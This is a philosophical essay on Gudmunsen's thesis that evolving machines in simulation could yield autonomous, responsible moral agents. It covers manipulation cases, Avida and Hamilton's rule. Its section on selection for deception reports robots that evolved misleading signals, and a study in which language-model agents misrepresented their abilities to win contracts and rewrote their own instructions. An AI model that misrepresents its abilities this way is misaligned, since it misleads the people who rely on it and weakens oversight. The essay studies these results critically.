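These experiments use evolution to obtain a kind of behaviour. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, thinks it could do something that ordinary design usually cannot, which is to produce a machine that is responsible for what it does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for its actions.
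2. An agent is responsible for its actions only if it is autonomous, in the sense of governing itself.
3. An agent is not autonomous if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does.
4. The causal source of a designed machine's actions is normally something its designer did.
5. Natural selection is not an agent, so a machine that evolved could be autonomous.

The causal source of an action is the cause with which it varies most reliably. If a woman goes home, the source is normally her own decision, because in most circumstances she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. A flat tyre might stop her, but whether she gets home depends much less reliably on her tyres.

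Gudmunsen grants that a designed machine could respond to moral reasons. He imagines one that applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations and does it as well as people do. But such a machine lacks autonomy because it always defers to others. The difficulty is making one machine both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons.

The strongest version of the argument would be that no designed agent can be autonomous, so artificial moral agents would have to evolve. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä seem to accept the premise about design. Gudmunsen rejects it because a designer can leave the decisive steps to chance or selection. He doubts that chance alone would produce a coherent agent, so he calls evolution the most promising route.

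### Does design exclude autonomy?

Much of the support for the third premise comes from imaginary cases of manipulation. In one case, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, scientists secretly give Beth, an easygoing academic, the values of her hard-working colleague Ann. Beth now works hard and is glad to. Ann and Beth have the same psychology, yet many people feel that only Ann is responsible for how she lives.

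A robot had no earlier values for its makers to replace, so it is more like Ernie, from another of Mele's cases. A goddess called Diana assembles the embryo that becomes Ernie, knowing exactly what he will do thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible for what he does. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that responsibility depends on what someone is like, not on how he came to be that way. John Martin Fischer thinks manipulation can remove responsibility if it leaves someone with a way of making decisions that is not his own, but he does not think this is true of someone like Ernie, who has made decisions the same way from the start.

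Gudmunsen thinks Diana's role is the reason Ernie is not responsible. This commits him to an odd view of a variant in which Beth's values are changed by an electrical field she happens to walk through, in exactly the same way as the scientists would have changed them. He accepts that she keeps her autonomy in this variant because no agent changed her values. But Beth has no more control over a freak field than over a team of scientists. Perhaps the cases feel different because the scientists can be blamed. That would be a reason to blame them as well, but it would not show that Beth governs herself in one case and not in the other.

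The fourth premise is doubtful for machines that do respond to reasons. Suppose a care robot accepts a patient's refusal of a drug because she understands what the drug does. If she had been confused, the robot would have called a doctor. Its designers did the same things in both cases. The robot's action varies with its assessment of the patient, just as the woman's journey varied with her decision. Gudmunsen would reply that the designers gave the robot every ability it uses and would have built it differently if they had wanted something else. But selection gave people the abilities they use, and he still allows that people are usually the source of their own actions.

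Design seems to threaten a robot's autonomy most when it fixes the outcome in advance. A robot built to accept every patient's refusal, to save the staff trouble, is carrying out its maker's decision. If its maker wanted it to find out what each patient needs, and did not know what it would find, the robot has at least some claim to making its own decisions. Whether it is also responsible may depend on other conditions philosophers have proposed, but it would not need to have evolved to meet the condition of autonomy.

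### The designer still chooses the game

Evolution might not satisfy it either, because someone has to set up the simulation. Gudmunsen discusses Avida, a program in which digital organisms live on a grid. Each has a genome made of instructions, which it carries out one by one and passes on with occasional mutations. In one experiment, the organisms evolved to solve a logical problem, even though some of the intermediate steps made them less competitive. In another, researchers added an instruction for helping others at a cost, and the organisms that helped only those with similar genomes did better than those that helped everyone.

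He does not regard these organisms as autonomous, because the researchers set the problems and the range of possible mutations, and so left their causal "fingerprints" on the result. He proposes a much more open-ended world, with a simple physics from which new organs could develop, and perhaps hot and cold regions, land and sea, so that no single way of living stayed best for long. Software would generate many such worlds, and the designer would have to choose one at random, since even picking those most likely to produce brains might undermine the organisms' autonomy.

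Such a project would need enormous computing power, and Gudmunsen acknowledges that only one species on Earth is known to have developed moral concepts. The project in its pure form would also be useless to a hospital, which would want someone to examine the organisms and keep the considerate ones. By Gudmunsen's standard, that selection puts their autonomy at risk, but without it nobody can vouch for how they will treat a patient.

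Most researchers intervene far more than he recommends. Pilgrim and colleagues produced careful or careless agents by changing what they penalised. In the helping game, defectors take over when the chance of another meeting is reduced from one in two to one in five. If a machine evolves to be helpful in a world that someone made favourable to helping, its helpfulness comes partly from that person's choice, much as it does for an agent trained with rewards set by a designer.

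### Selection for deception

Dario Floreano, Laurent Keller and colleagues in Switzerland evolved the neural networks that control small robots. In an experiment they published in 2007, groups of robots looked for food in an arena that also contained poison, and each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Useful signals evolved when the robots in a group were closely related, or when the researchers selected whole groups by their joint success. When the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected the best individuals, the robots tended to light up away from the food, and their groups found less food than they would have without lights.

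In a second experiment, published in 2009, the robots at first flashed at random. Successful robots gathered at the food, so the light was brightest there and revealed where the food was. Because the robots were competing for places at the food, they soon evolved to flash less near it. They never stopped completely, because as the light became less informative, hiding it brought less advantage and selection for doing so weakened.

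"Deception" here describes an effect, as "altruism" does when biologists apply it to bees, because robots with only a dozen or so artificial neurons do not intend to mislead. Still, nobody programmed the misleading signals, and the same process produced honest ones when the robots' interests coincided. Language models can describe themselves in words, which gives them more ways to mislead. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ying and others in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work by doing so. The agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results, which is closer to individual learning than to selection among agents.

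People evolved to lie as well as to keep promises, so an engineer who reproduced that process faithfully should expect both. Deception in the simulations therefore doesn't mean that they failed to imitate human evolution.

### A different world, a different morality

Gudmunsen expects cooperation to evolve in almost any complex world, since it is common among animals and game theory explains why it is advantageous. This is plausible for some kind of cooperation, but game theory shows that cooperation is advantageous only under certain conditions, and he himself notes that organisms do not evolve to cooperate where one can gain only at another's expense. In 2011, Floreano, Keller and Markus Waibel found that robots evolved to share food when Hamilton's rule predicted it, so how much they shared depended on how closely related the researchers had made them.

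Digital organisms might also reproduce by making exact copies of themselves. Relatedness between copies would then be 1, which is rare among people, and Hamilton's rule would favour any sacrifice in which another copy gains more than the one making it loses. Such organisms might not be disturbed by pushing one copy off a footbridge to save five, or even two. That attitude would make sense among copies, but a care home could not let them apply it to its residents.

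Human evolution is hard to use as a yardstick for a machine's moral behaviour because variation, inheritance and selection could produce one machine that shares its food and another that hides it. Deciding which machine behaved better requires judging their behaviour by some moral standard. Evolved machines could be scored by their agreement with people, but the standard would then be the moral views people now hold, as in Howard and Muntean's proposal.

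The simulations are more useful for testing explanations of human capacities. If guilt dies out in a model unless partners show it too, researchers have some reason to look for a similar condition in the human past, and to ask whether a machine that will deal with strangers needs guilt at all. The answer depends on the model's assumptions, and might reverse if apologising reduced an agent's payoff by a different amount.

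Gudmunsen proposes another use for evolved machines, which depends on their being different from us. He thinks people share biases that they cannot correct by consulting one another, and that agents with a moral nature of their own could help expose them. A machine that agreed with people about everything would not help with this. If a machine disagreed, its view might reflect something people had missed, or merely the fact that it evolved in a world where copies are easy to make. People would have to examine its reasons to find out which.
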